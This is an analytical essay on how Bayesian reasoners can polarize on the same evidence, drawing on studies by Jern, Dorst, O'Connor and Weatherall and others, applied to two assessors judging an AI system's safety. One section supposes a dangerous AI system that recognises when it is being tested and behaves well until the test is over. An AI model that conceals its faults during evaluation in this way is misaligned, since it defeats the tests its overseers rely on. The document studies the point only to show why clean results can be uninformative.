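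They examined networks containing a hypothesis, the data and at most one other variable. These fall into two families. In one, every path from the starting variables to the data runs through the hypothesis. The two people then agree on how probable the data are if the hypothesis is true and how probable if it is false, so they have the same likelihood ratio and must revise their beliefs in the same direction, however different their priors.

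In the other family, some path reaches the data without passing through the hypothesis. In the simplest case, the data have a second cause. The probability of the data given the hypothesis is then an average over the values of that cause, and each person weights those values by their own credences. Two people can therefore agree on every entry in the tables and still have likelihood ratios on opposite sides of 1.

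Jern and colleagues illustrate this with an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two spectators see the board and agree that white is winning. One believes that Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other believes that Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is better. They agree on what counts as good chess, and learning who is playing white would settle their dispute.

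Contrary updating can also bring people closer together, when the person with the higher credence moves down and the other moves up. Jern and colleagues show that any of these networks that permits this kind of convergence also permits polarization, so the two can't be distinguished by treating the first as sometimes rational and the second as always irrational, as textbooks often have. Polarization also doesn't require carefully chosen probabilities. When Jern and colleagues assigned random probabilities to the networks of the second family, 20,000 times for each setting, two simulated people polarized in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials.

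### A system that can recognise the test

The "nothing found" result from Ruth and Karl's test can have a second cause of this kind. Suppose that some systems can tell when they are being tested, perhaps because test inputs look unlike ordinary ones, and that a dangerous system with this ability behaves well until the test is over. Ruth and Karl agree that "nothing found" has probability 0.95 if the system is dangerous and can recognise the test, and 0.2, as before, if it is dangerous and cannot. If the system is harmless, the probability is 0.8 whether or not it can recognise the test.

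They also agree, at 10%, on how likely the system is to be dangerous. They disagree only about recognition, to which Ruth gives 10% and Karl 90%, and both treat it as independent of whether the system is dangerous. Writing *r* for a person's credence in recognition, the probability of a clean result from a dangerous system is:

0.95*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*) = 0.2 + 0.75*r*

This is 0.275 for Ruth and 0.875 for Karl. Dividing by 0.8 gives likelihood ratios of 0.34 and 1.09, so the clean result lowers Ruth's probability from 10% to 3.7% and raises Karl's from 10% to 10.8%.

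| State of the system | Probability of "nothing found" | Ruth, before and after | Karl, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, recognises the test | 0.95 | 1% → 1.3% | 9% → 10.6% |
| Dangerous, does not recognise it | 0.2 | 9% → 2.4% | 1% → 0.2% |
| Harmless | 0.8 | 90% → 96.3% | 90% → 89.2% |

The direction of the update changes where the likelihood ratio equals 1, when 0.2 + 0.75*r* = 0.8, or *r* = 80%. Anyone more than 80% confident that the system can recognise the test should be more worried after a clean result than before, whatever prior probability they gave to its being dangerous.

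Even so, they should be only slightly more worried. Someone certain that the system could recognise the test would move from 10% to 11.7%, whereas someone certain that it could not would move to 2.7%. Doubts about a test mainly make its clean results uninformative. Karl's credence rises only because the test raises false alarms on 20% of harmless systems, so a system that hides its faults is more likely to get a clean result than one without any. If the false alarm rate were 5%, a harmless system would also have a 0.95 probability of a clean result, and the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1, whatever Karl believed about recognition. Before accusing Karl of perverse reasoning, a colleague should therefore ask what he thinks the false alarm rate is.

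Running the same test again can widen the disagreement. If recognition is a fixed trait of the system and the test's errors are otherwise independent, four clean results leave Ruth at 2.2% and Karl at 16.6%, twice as far apart as after one. Investigating whether the system can recognise the test would do more to bring them together. This question is a crux for them, meaning that its answer would change the opinion of at least one party. After one clean test, both would be at 11.7% if they learned that the system had the ability, and at 2.7% if they learned that it lacked it.

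### The death penalty and nuclear power

In 1979, the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper published the best-known study of polarization. As Jern and colleagues describe it, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter crime and the other that they do not. Afterward, supporters believed more strongly in deterrence and opponents believed in it less.

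Lord and his colleagues also recorded how opinions changed after each study, on a scale from −8 to +8. A single study mostly moved both groups in the same direction, but the favourable study moved supporters more and the unfavourable one moved opponents more. Participants also rated how well each study was done and how convincing it was, and the ratings of supporters and opponents differed by about 2.5 points on a 17-point scale.

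Lord, Ross and Lepper did not object to these ratings, since they accepted that a person may reasonably doubt a study that contradicts a well-supported belief, such as a report of a herbal cure for cancer. They objected that participants discounted the unwelcome study because of their belief and then treated the remaining evidence as further support for that belief.

Jern and colleagues constructed two networks in which Bayesians can move further apart after seeing the same evidence. In one, a study's findings depend on both the truth and the consensus among researchers. Alice gives deterrence a probability of 80%, but gives only 20% to the claim that most researchers believe in it. Bob's figures are the reverse. Both assume that a study finds the truth with probability 0.9 if the consensus is right, but is as likely to go one way as the other if it is wrong. One favourable and one unfavourable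 study, in a given order, then have probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the consensus is right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it is wrong. Mixed findings therefore suggest that the consensus is wrong. Since Alice thinks that most researchers reject deterrence, her credence in it rises from 80% to 88%, while Bob's falls from 20% to 12%.

The other network replaces the yes-or-no question with four strengths of deterrent effect. Alice thinks a very strong effect is much more likely than a very weak one. When one study reports a very strong effect and another reports a very weak one, she treats the second result as probably a fluke, and her confidence rises from 80% to 85%. Bob's confidence falls from 20% to 15%.

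Both networks reproduce the step-by-step pattern in the data with one exception. In the data, supporters who had already read the favourable study became slightly more confident after reading the unfavourable one. Lord and his colleagues did not report how much individual answers varied, so this increase may have been due to chance.

These reconstructions refute Ross and Anderson's claim that no imaginable strategy would produce such a result. Jern and colleagues claim no more than this, because nobody asked the participants what they thought researchers believed. Asking them would be an easy way to test the consensus network. If supporters turned out to think that most researchers agreed with them, the same tables would lower Alice's credence from 80% to 69%, and the network could not explain why supporters became more confident. The network also does not justify discarding the unwelcome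 study altogether. A Bayesian in Alice's position keeps some credence that the study is right, so a person who discards it will end up overconfident.

In a study closer to safety assessment, Plous (1991) gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same description of a real technical breakdown that safeguards had kept from becoming a disaster. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more certain that it was unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that the two groups expected different things of a safe plant. A contained breakdown is evidence of safety to someone who thinks breakdowns are inevitable and good plants contain them, but evidence against it to someone who expects a safe plant to have no breakdowns.

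Jern and colleagues give no probabilities for this case, but they do for a study by Batson (1975) with a similar structure. Batson's participants read a story in which church leaders covered up evidence against Christianity. Strong believers then became more confident in their faith, while weak believers became less confident. Jern and colleagues suppose that a Christian worldview makes a person more likely to believe and makes her expect others to challenge her faith. With their figures, the story raises a believer's confidence from 82% to 87% and lowers a sceptic's from 18% to 14%.

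In two further studies, one on the assassination of John F. Kennedy and one on eight topics including marijuana and tuition fees, only participants with strong opinions polarized. Jern and colleagues concede that their networks do not explain the difference between these participants and those with weak opinions.

### An experiment with known priors

To avoid guessing what participants assumed, Jern and colleagues supplied the priors in an experiment. They recruited 417 people online and showed them a chart of how many earlier patients had each of four diseases, two in each of two classes. Participants rated which class a new patient's disease belonged to on a scale from −100 to +100, then saw two contradictory test results and answered again.

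The Bayesian answer depends on which diseases the tests indicate. In the published illustration, which uses less extreme numbers than the experiment, the most common disease has a prior of 40% and its class has a prior of 65%. Each test identifies the right disease 70% of the time. If one result indicates that disease and the other indicates a disease from the opposite class with a prior of 5%, the second result is probably wrong, and credence in the initially favoured class rises from 65% to 82%. If the results instead indicate the less common disease of the favoured class and the more common disease of the other class, credence in the favoured class falls to 50%. In a control condition, the results indicated only the classes, so they cancelled out.

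Among participants who also had to say which result was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain when they should have, compared with 22% in the control condition, and 63% became less certain when they should have, compared with 39%. Without the extra question, the differences were in the same direction and still statistically significant, but the most common response among people who should have become more certain was to become less certain, at 40%.

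As a description of how people reason, the Bayesian account gets the direction of the differences right but often fails to predict what individuals do. The experiment also tested polarization only indirectly, because everyone saw the same chart and the experimenters changed the test results rather than the priors. In the model, this is equivalent to giving people different priors and the same results, because the disease names are interchangeable. The experiment's strength is that the disease was invented, so participants had no reason to prefer either answer, and a wish to reach a particular conclusion can't explain the differences.

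### Which forms of polarization remain impossible

Bayes' theorem still rules out some forms of polarization. In *Bayesian Polarization*, Danenberg (2026) considers two people who agree on how probable a result is in every complete state of the world. When they learn the result, each person's credence in a state rises exactly when the result was more probable in that state than she expected overall. The result's probability in the state that made it most probable must be higher than either person's overall probability for it, so both people's credence in that state rises. Likewise, both people's credence in the state that made the result least probable falls.

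In Ruth and Karl's table, both became more confident that the system was dangerous and could recognise the test, and less confident that it was dangerous and could not. They moved in opposite directions only on "harmless", where the probability of the evidence, 0.8, lies between its probabilities in the other two states. Their credences about danger diverged because danger combines two states, and the one that became less probable made up a larger share of Ruth's credence in danger than of Karl's.

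Polarization is limited when experts disagree only about where a risk falls on a single scale. Suppose risk comes in five levels, from negligible to severe, and Ruth and Karl agree on how probable each test result is at each level. The economists Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved in 2013 that no result can then shift her whole probability distribution towards the low end and his towards the high end. Their average estimates may still move apart. But if their whole distributions shift in opposite directions, they must disagree about something besides the level of risk, such as how the test works.

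With two questions, experts can polarize on both after learning evidence that favours neither side. Danenberg's example concerns economic and immigration policy, but the same numbers fit a system with two components, each safe or unsafe. Ruth gives 3/8 to both being safe, 1/8 to both being unsafe and 1/4 to each of the mixed cases. Karl gives 1/8 to both being safe, 3/8 to both being unsafe and 1/4 to each mixed case. They then learn that the components share a design, so both are safe or both are unsafe. Ruth's credence that any one component is unsafe falls from 37.5% to 25%, and Karl's rises from 62.5% to 75%.

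Now suppose the components back each other up, so the system is dangerous only if both are unsafe. Ruth's credence that the system is dangerous doubles from 12.5% to 25%, and Karl's doubles from 37.5% to 75%. If instead one unsafe component is enough to make the system dangerous, her credence falls from 62.5% to 25% and his from 87.5% to 75%. In both cases, their credences about the system move in the same direction, although their credences about each component move in opposite directions. An observer who compared only their reports on the components would misread how the evidence had affected their judgments about the system.

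Danenberg's general results say how far this can go. For two components they are:

| Claims on which Ruth and Karl polarize | After one result | After unlimited results of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Each component is unsafe, taken separately | Possible | Possible |
| Those claims, and "both are unsafe" | Possible | Impossible |
| All of those, and "at least one is unsafe" | Impossible | Impossible |

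The middle row changes over time because a result that polarizes people on "both are unsafe" must be more probable in some states than in others, so if such results keep arriving, they eventually reveal the true state. Lasting polarization requires evidence that can never distinguish the truth from some alternative, and the long-run theorems on merging opinions don't apply to such evidence. For two yes-or-no questions, Danenberg proves that essentially only evidence that the answers match can polarize people permanently on both, so evidence that clearly favours one side cannot. Matching here means that the answer one person finds more likely on one question goes with the answer she finds more likely on the other.

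Danenberg compares this with journalists' efforts to be balanced. Oreskes and Conway's history of the tobacco industry describes how companies used the Fairness Doctrine, an American rule on balanced broadcasting, to prolong the controversy over smoking. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this case, because the broadcasts did not present the same evidence in the way the model requires, but the comparison shows why balanced information may not bring people together.

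### Opinions that form clusters

If evidence links several questions, a whole community can split into the same groups on all of them. Freeborn (2024) simulated this in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, using the example of a barometer. Members of a population have different credences about whether the air pressure is low and whether the barometer works. They agree that the barometer will probably read "low" if it works and the pressure is low, or if it systematically reads wrong and the pressure is not low. They then receive twenty identical pieces of inconclusive evidence that it reads "low".

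The 40 simulated people start with credences spread evenly over both questions and end up in two clusters. One cluster believes that the pressure is low and the barometer works, and the other believes that the pressure is not low and the barometer misleads. Freeborn calls this factionalization, because opinions on different questions become correlated as they move apart. A larger network with five beliefs produces four clusters. None of the simulated people distrusts anyone else, since they receive all their evidence directly.

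Freeborn also argues that such people should never expect their opinions to scatter without becoming correlated. Since they agree on how the questions are related, each must expect shared evidence to bring their complete sets of credences closer together, even if their opinions on individual questions move apart. In the abstract, Freeborn makes the stronger claim that only convergence or factionalization is possible. But the proof covers only what the people should expect, and Freeborn accepts in a footnote that a surprising result could produce another outcome.

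A later paper, *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026), offers a real case. In September 2018 Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh, then a nominee to the US Supreme Court, testified before a Senate committee. Before the hearing, 42% of Americans in one poll were unsure whom to believe, 32% believed Ford and 26% believed Kavanaugh. Days later, 22% were unsure, 45% believed Ford and 33% believed Kavanaugh. Among Democrats, 73% believed Ford, and among Republicans, 74% believed Kavanaugh. These results are consistent with the model but are weak evidence for it, because polls count the people on each side and do not measure how each person's credence changed. The public had also been exposed to several days of partisan commentary as well as the testimony.

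For experts, the model suggests an easier check. If background assumptions are causing a dispute about safety, assessors' opinions about the system should correlate with their opinions about the test. Asking assessors about both would show whether they do, although motivated reasoning could produce the same correlation. Asking about the test before the result comes in would help distinguish the two explanations.

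### Polarization that people can foresee

Some reactions to evidence are irrational whatever a person's priors. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin comes up red, black or green. A Bayesian's current credence must equal the average of her possible credences after the spin, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is, so it cannot rise after every outcome. Mathematicians call this equality the martingale property.

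In the recognition example, Ruth's credence before the test is 10%. She thinks there is a 75% chance of a clean result, which would lower her credence to 3.7%, and a 25% chance that the test will find a problem, which would raise it to 28.7%. The average of these two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 10%. She can be fairly sure that her credence will fall, but the smaller chance of a larger rise exactly balances this.

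The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, objects that real people can often foresee a net change in their own opinions. He imagines Nathan, who is about to start following American politics and gives 50% each to "abortion is wrong" and "guns increase safety". Nathan treats the two claims as independent, so he also gives 50% to their matching, with both true or both false. But he knows that most people who follow politics accept both claims or reject both. Suppose he thinks there is a 40% chance that he will become at least 70% confident that both are true, and a 40% chance that he will become at least 70% confident that both are false. His expected future credence that the claims match is then at least 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, whereas a standard Bayesian's would equal the current 50%.

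Dorst's general argument does not assume that Nathan treats the claims as independent. The covariance a standard Bayesian now assigns to two claims equals the covariance he expects to assign them later plus the covariance between his future opinions about them. Nathan expects his future opinions to be positively correlated, so the last term is positive. Unless he has reason to expect that he will later see the claims as less closely linked, the equation cannot hold.

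The objection does not apply to every prediction of polarization. Ruth and Karl both start at 10% and can both foresee that the test will divide them, since finding a problem would raise her credence to 28.7% and lower his to 6.5%. Karl can also expect Ruth's credence to fall, to 8.5% on average, because he thinks a clean result is more likely than she does. But neither can expect their own credence to change on average. The clusters in Freeborn's simulation don't break this rule either, because people would have formed different clusters if the barometer had read "high".

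Dorst's argument therefore counts against the standard Bayesian model as a description of people like Nathan, but it does not refute the model as advice. A standard Bayesian would tell Nathan that if he expects to be at 56% after learning more, he should move to 56% now. Similarly, an assessor who expects the next round of review to leave her more worried on average should be more worried already, or should ask what is wrong with the review.

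A comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* defends Nathan differently. It argues that if he doesn't yet know each party's positions, learning them could itself raise his credence that the two claims are either both true or both false. Dorst replies that in real life, people already know the parties' positions when they are about to form political opinions.

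Dorst's own alternative changes the theory so that Nathan counts as rational. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), he calls evidence ambiguous when a person cannot be sure what it is rational to conclude from it. He counts a way of updating as rational if a person should expect to do at least as well by using the evidence as by ignoring it. Given this standard, he proves that predictable polarization can be rational if and only if the evidence is ambiguous.

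One source of ambiguity is searching for something that may not be there. Suppose a person has to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to form a word. If she finds a word, she knows the answer, but if she doesn't, she may be unsure how far to lower her credence, because she may have missed a word she should have seen. Searching then improves her accuracy more when there is a word than when there is none, and over many searches her credences can drift upwards in a way she could have predicted. Dorst reports an experiment that supports this effect and simulations in which it produces confirmation bias.

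The same could happen in a safety review. If Karl looks hardest for flaws in reassuring tests and Ruth looks hardest for flaws in alarming ones, each will find real flaws, and each search may be worthwhile. Their opinions could still diverge in directions both could have predicted. If Dorst is right, having both examine both kinds of test would help more than telling either to be less biased.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* denies that such evidence has to be ambiguous. The searcher can assign a probability to each combination of whether the string contains a word and whether she finds one. If half the strings contain a word and she finds 60% of those, a failed search should lower her credence from 50% to 29%. She succeeds 30% of the time and fails 70%, so her average credence after searching is still 50%, with no predictable drift. This argument works if the searcher knows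 how often she misses words. It is less convincing for a reviewer who has found no flaw in an unfamiliar kind of test, because she has no record of the flaws she has missed and may have no good way to judge how hard a flaw in this test would be to see.

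## How trust in other people's results creates lasting camps

Ruth and Karl have so far judged a test that both could inspect. But experts learn many results only from other people's reports, so they also have to judge the source. A report can change their opinions of both the claim and its source.

### One report from an uncertain source

In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter use a simple model of source reliability from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one reports at random, whatever the truth is. A person's trust in a source is the probability she assigns to its being reliable.

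Suppose Ruth gives 10% to a system's being dangerous and, independently, 60% to a laboratory's being reliable. She thinks an unreliable laboratory would report "dangerous" half the time. The laboratory then reports "dangerous". In 1,000 cases like this one, she would expect:

| System and laboratory | Cases | Reports of "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous system, reliable laboratory | 60 | 60 |
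| Dangerous system, unreliable laboratory | 40 | 20 |
| Safe system, reliable laboratory | 540 | 0 |
| Safe system, unreliable laboratory | 360 | 180 |

The laboratory reports danger in 260 cases. The system is dangerous in 80 of them, so the report raises Ruth's credence in danger from 10% to 31%. The laboratory is reliable in only 60 of the 260, so the same report lowers her trust in it from 60% to 23%.

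Her trust falls because the report surprised her. She multiplies the odds that the laboratory is reliable by 1/5, which is her prior credence in danger (0.1) divided by the chance that an unreliable laboratory would report danger (0.5). If Karl starts with the same trust in the laboratory but a 90% credence in danger, he multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5. His trust rises to 73%, and his credence in danger rises to 97%.

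Henderson and Gebharter show that one report can polarize people about the source in this way, but never about the claim. In their model, an unreliable laboratory is uninformative but has no tendency to report the opposite of the truth, so a report of danger is always at least some evidence of danger.

### Agreeing on the claim but not on the sources

Two conflicting reports can polarize people about the claim itself, even if they agreed about it beforehand. Suppose Ruth and Karl both start by giving the claim a 10% probability. Laboratory A then reports "dangerous" and laboratory B reports "safe". Ruth trusts A at 40% and B at 60%, while Karl trusts A at 60% and B at 40%.

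Ruth assigns a likelihood ratio of 7/3 to A's report and 1/4 to B's. Together these multiply her odds by 7/12, so her credence falls to 6%. Karl assigns them ratios of 4 and 3/7, which together multiply his odds by 12/7, so his credence rises to 16%. One combined ratio is below 1 and the other is above it, as polarization requires.

Henderson and Gebharter show that two people who disagree about a claim won't polarize unless they also differ in how much they trust the sources. Their model keeps each person's initial trust independent of her view of the claim, so nobody discounts a laboratory in advance because she expects to dislike its findings. Polarization is still possible, but if every combination of trust levels is equally likely, at most a quarter of pairs polarize after one favourable and one unfavourable report. Adding more reports does not raise that maximum.

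A split like this also doesn't have to last. Ruth and Karl both thought danger unlikely, so both end up trusting B more than A. Karl's trust in A drops from 60% to 12%, while his trust in B rises from 40% to 48%. Suppose the two laboratories then disagree in the same way about another system, which Ruth and Karl again consider 10% likely to be dangerous. If each laboratory is as reliable as it was before, Ruth's credence in danger falls to 2% and Karl's falls to 5%, so both now side with B.

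### Laputa

Trust is more likely to diverge when people disagree about the claim from the start, as it did when Karl began at 90%. Laputa, a computer simulation by Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson, tracks what happens over many exchanges. *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson 2020) describes how the simulation works and defends its results.

The simulated people want to know whether a claim is true. Each has a credence in the claim, an outside source of evidence that nobody else consults, and links to some of the others. They can tell each other only "true" or "false" and can't share their evidence. For each source, a person spreads her credence over every possible rate of accuracy, from always wrong to always right. When a message arrives, she conditionalizes on this source having sent it, which updates both her credence in the claim and her opinion of the source.

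A source in Laputa can therefore be worse than random, and a person who thinks it is will treat its messages as evidence for the opposite. Four rules follow from Bayes' theorem:

| | From a source she thinks is usually right | From a source she thinks is usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Message she expected | Her view strengthens and her trust rises | Her view weakens and her trust rises |
| Message she did not expect | Her view weakens and her trust falls | Her view strengthens and her trust falls |

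In Olsson's example, Mary's credence in a claim is 75% and John's is 25%. Mary expects a certain source to be right 54% of the time, and John expects 46%. When the source says "true", Mary moves to about 78% and John to about 22%. After 20 steps, they are almost certain of opposite answers. Even if both had expected the source to be right 50% of the time, they would have started to polarize one message later, because the first "true" would have raised Mary's trust in the source and lowered John's while leaving their credences in the claim unchanged.

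Whole groups behave less uniformly. In 2013 Olsson simulated 1,000 groups whose members talked only among themselves and began with trust averaging 75% and credences averaging just above 50%. After ten rounds nearly everyone was certain the claim was true. Camps formed when people trusted colleagues who tended to give false reports or distrusted colleagues who told the truth.

Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018) modeled trust differently and simulated 285 kinds of group. All of them polarized to some degree, most of them as far as the measure allowed. To look for the cause, they held trust fixed, and the groups still split, though more slowly. They also tested whether the groups polarized because people counted repeated messages as new evidence. They barred people from sending another message until they had heard from their outside source again, and the groups still reached maximum polarization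 within 30 steps.

Pallavicini and colleagues conclude that the simulated people in Laputa are not fully rational, because they don't also lose some trust in their own inquiries when they find that an equally careful colleague disagrees with them. Olsson replies that groups can split even when nobody makes inquiries, in which case this remedy would change nothing. His reply defeats the proposal as stated, but a critic could still say that disagreement should make people less sure of the claim itself. Olsson traces the camps to two features of the model: people judge a source by whether they expected its message, and they allow that a source may be systematically wrong. Both seem reasonable for someone who has no other way to check the source.

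Olsson also argues that a group can benefit from discussions that polarize it, but this argument is weaker. He measures benefit by the group's average credence in the truth. If the claim is true and John starts at 10% and Mary at 75%, they end near 0 and 100%, so the average rises from 42.5% to about 50%. But John is now nearly certain of something false. Average squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rises from 0.44 to about 0.5, so the pair does worse by that measure.

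### Scientists who share all their data

People in Laputa exchange only verdicts. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) shows that camps can last even when people exchange data.

The simulated scientists choose between two actions, such as two treatments. They all know that action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds somewhat more often than A, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either somewhat higher or somewhat lower. Each scientist starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round, those with a credence above 50% try B a fixed number of times, and the others use A. Everyone then sees all the results. Only trials of B teach them anything, because they already know how often A succeeds.

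If the scientists take all data at face value, they always reach a consensus, and usually the right one. Occasionally a run of bad luck with B lowers everyone's confidence in it below 50%. Nobody then tries B again, so the mistake is permanent.

O'Connor and Weatherall next let the scientists doubt each other's data. When Ian reports a result E, Jill asks how likely it is that he really obtained it. If her answer is *q*, her new credence in the hypothesis H that B is better is:

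P(H | E) × *q* + P(H | not-E) × (1 − *q*)

This is Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for uncertain evidence. The value of *q* depends on *d*, the difference between Jill's and Ian's credences, and on *m*, a number that sets how quickly mistrust grows:

*q* = 1 − min(1, *m* × *d*) × (1 − P(E))

Here P(E) is the probability Jill gave the result before Ian reported it. If they hold the same credence, *q* is 1 and she accepts his data completely. As *d* grows, *q* falls, and when *m* × *d* reaches 1, *q* equals P(E) and his report no longer changes her beliefs. With *m* at 2, she ignores anyone whose credence differs from hers by 50 percentage points or more.

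This kind of mistrust can reinforce itself. Suppose Ian is at 60% and Jill at 30%, B's true success rate is 60%, and *m* is 2. Ian tries B ten times, succeeds seven times, and moves to 88%. Jill would move to 68% if she fully accepted the data, but she discounts them and moves only to 45%. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 30 to 43 points, so she will discount his next result more heavily.

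The simulation can end with some scientists holding credences above 99% and the rest stuck at different credences of 50% or less. The doubters use only A, so they produce no evidence about B, and their credences are too far from the believers' for them to accept the believers' evidence. In another version of the model, *q* can drop below P(E), so that Jill treats a report of success from a colleague with a distant credence as evidence of failure. The doubters' credences then fall below 1%, and more scientists end up wrong.

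O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 scientists, running each combination of settings 1,000 times. In the version where scientists ignore colleagues whose beliefs are too far from their own, 50% of all runs ended in camps, 40% in consensus on the true belief and 10% in consensus on the false one. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, since the proportions depend on the settings chosen. They also count a single permanent dissenter as polarization, so the 50% includes runs in which all but one scientist agreed.

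The general pattern is more robust. As mistrust increased, camps became more common and a larger share of scientists held the false belief. Other formulas for the discount gave similar results, as long as scientists stopped listening completely at some distance. If distant colleagues always keep a little influence, the group eventually agrees. This happens when *m* is 1, for instance, but consensus then takes two to three times as long as it does without mistrust. An observer partway through could easily mistake the delay for a permanent split.

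### Camps that span unrelated questions

In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) give the scientists two or three unrelated problems of the same kind. Jill now decides how much to trust Ian's data by the distance between their beliefs on all the problems combined. If they agree completely about one treatment but are certain of opposite conclusions about another, the distance is 1, and when *m* is 1 she ignores his data on both.

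Opinions on the different problems became more strongly correlated than when scientists judged trust separately for each problem. In one set of simulations, half of the group was already certain that one treatment worked and the other half was certain that it did not. When they took up a new question, they tended to divide into the same two groups. Chance determined which group ended up right, because the old belief favoured neither answer. At high levels of mistrust, four camps appeared, one for each combination of beliefs, and scientists held fewer true beliefs on average.

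These factions differ from the clusters in Freeborn's barometer simulation, where the evidence itself linked the questions. Here the only link is whom people listen to. This suggests a way to tell the two apart in practice. If assessors' opinions about software and hardware are correlated even though no evidence connects the two subjects, shared evidence can't explain the pattern, but selective trust might. A common ideology or employer might also explain it, as Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge. They claim only that factions can form without one.

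Their result also depends on how people combine several disagreements. In their model, each new topic can only add to the distance between two people. They point out that someone might instead judge a colleague by the topic they agree on most. More topics would then give people more reasons to trust each other.

### Disagreement over what a result is worth

Scientists can form camps without doubting anyone's data if they disagree about how diagnostic the data are, meaning how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another. Ignaz Semmelweis found that handwashing sharply reduced deaths from puerperal fever, and he gave this observation far more weight than other doctors did.

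In a 2023 simulation, all the scientists see every result and accept it as accurate. The hypothesis they are testing is true, so experiments give a positive outcome 50% of the time. They all know the rate would be 60% if the hypothesis were false, but they disagree about the rate to expect if it is true. Those who expect either 30% or 70% turn against the hypothesis, because the 50% they observe is closer to 60% than to the rate they expected.

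After each batch of results, the scientists discuss this expected rate, but only with colleagues whose credences and expected rates are both close enough to their own. Each scientist then adopts the average rate in that circle, as in averaging models of opinion, and reassesses all the evidence so far.

Larger batches of data can make matters worse here. Suppose three scientists start at 50%, and exactly half of the outcomes are positive:

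| Rate expected if the hypothesis is true | Credence after 10 outcomes | Credence after 100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 0.1% |
| 50% (correct) | 55% | 89% |
| 70% | 34% | 0.1% |

Suppose the three scientists will talk only to those within 30 points of them in both credence and expected rate. If they talk after seeing 10 outcomes, the one in the middle can talk to both of the others, which moves the others' expected rates to 40% and 60%. After another 10 outcomes, all three are close enough to talk, and they settle on 50%, the correct rate. If they instead see 100 outcomes before talking, the middle scientist's credence is too far from the others' for them to talk, and the two who are wrong differ too much in their expected rates to correct each other. Those two become certain of a falsehood because they learned too much before discussing what the results meant.

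In the simulation, this effect was strong mainly when scientists were willing to discuss expected rates up to 20 to 40 points from their own, and when their initial views were widely spread. The biggest change came between batches of 5 and batches of 25. Small batches also had drawbacks. Agreement took longer and, under some settings, the whole group was more likely to agree on the wrong answer. Across all settings, groups reached the correct consensus 78% of the time on average.

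These findings favour discussing how to interpret a result before it arrives, but they are not a reason to run smaller studies. The advice depends on the simulation's assumption that the scientists' initial expectations average out close to the correct rate. If a whole field shared the same misconception about a test, discussion could spread it.

### Discounting that Bayes' theorem does and does not support

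In Henderson and Gebharter's model and in Laputa, changes in trust follow from Bayes' theorem once people have priors about their sources. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall instead chose a formula that ties trust to the distance between people's beliefs. They call this way of judging colleagues justifiable but don't claim that it is rational. They note that one could always find some set of beliefs about Ian's reporting habits that would make Jill's discount ordinary Bayesian updating, which shows that the discount is coherent but doesn't show that it is well founded.

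Jill has a plausible reason to start discounting Ian's results, because if she trusts her own judgment, his disagreement suggests that he has made mistakes. Ignoring him completely is harder to justify. Suppose Ruth puts only 5% trust in each laboratory that disagrees with her. In Henderson and Gebharter's model, if unreliable laboratories again report danger half the time, each report of danger still multiplies her odds by about 1.105. Independent reports of danger from 50 such laboratories would multiply her odds by about 150 and raise her credence from 10% to 94%.

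She could hold out against all of them only if she gave them no trust, suspected that they shared a flaw, or believed that they tended to report the opposite of the truth. A shared flaw is the most plausible, and she can investigate it, such as by checking whether the laboratories use the same test. Freeborn and colleagues point out that a Bayesian network can include beliefs about the reliability of people and evidence sources. A modeller could use such a network to derive the discount from these suspicions instead of choosing a formula for it.

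Some distrust is also useful. In O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations every scientist is honest, so ignoring anyone's data can only do harm. But real communities have had to deal with bodies such as the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which selectively shared misleading results. Holman and Bruner (2015) simulated a group with one permanently biased member and found that the others did better if they could give less weight to sources whose results looked improbable to them. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting a source when its data persistently differ from most other people's, whatever its opinions. This takes more work than comparing opinions, but it avoids distrusting honest colleagues merely because they disagree.

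### Simulations that exchange arguments

Experts in a real dispute exchange reasons, but most of these simulations leave reasons out. O'Connor and Weatherall describe one exception, by Singer and colleagues, in which people with limited memories share reasons for and against a claim. When they forget only reasons that conflict with their current conclusion, the group can polarize without anyone distrusting anyone else.

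*A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) presents a more general tool called NormAN. The user starts with a Bayesian network, such as a standard teaching example that links lung cancer to smoking, shortness of breath and X-ray results. One variable, such as lung cancer, is the disputed claim, and the program sets it to true or false. It then generates the other facts at random, with the probabilities that the network implies. Simulated people discover some of these facts and pass them on as arguments. The user chooses whether they pass on a random fact, the one that most affected their own opinion, or the one they heard most recently.

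In the basic version of NormAN, everyone knows the correct network and combines the facts by Bayes' theorem. Each person also keeps a list of the facts she has heard, so hearing one again doesn't change her belief. People who start with the same prior therefore disagree only if they have heard different facts. This makes the model well suited to studying how selective communication divides a group. To study distrust or disputes about how a test works, a modeller would have to give people different networks, which Assaad and colleagues propose as an extension.

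### Evidence from real people and communities

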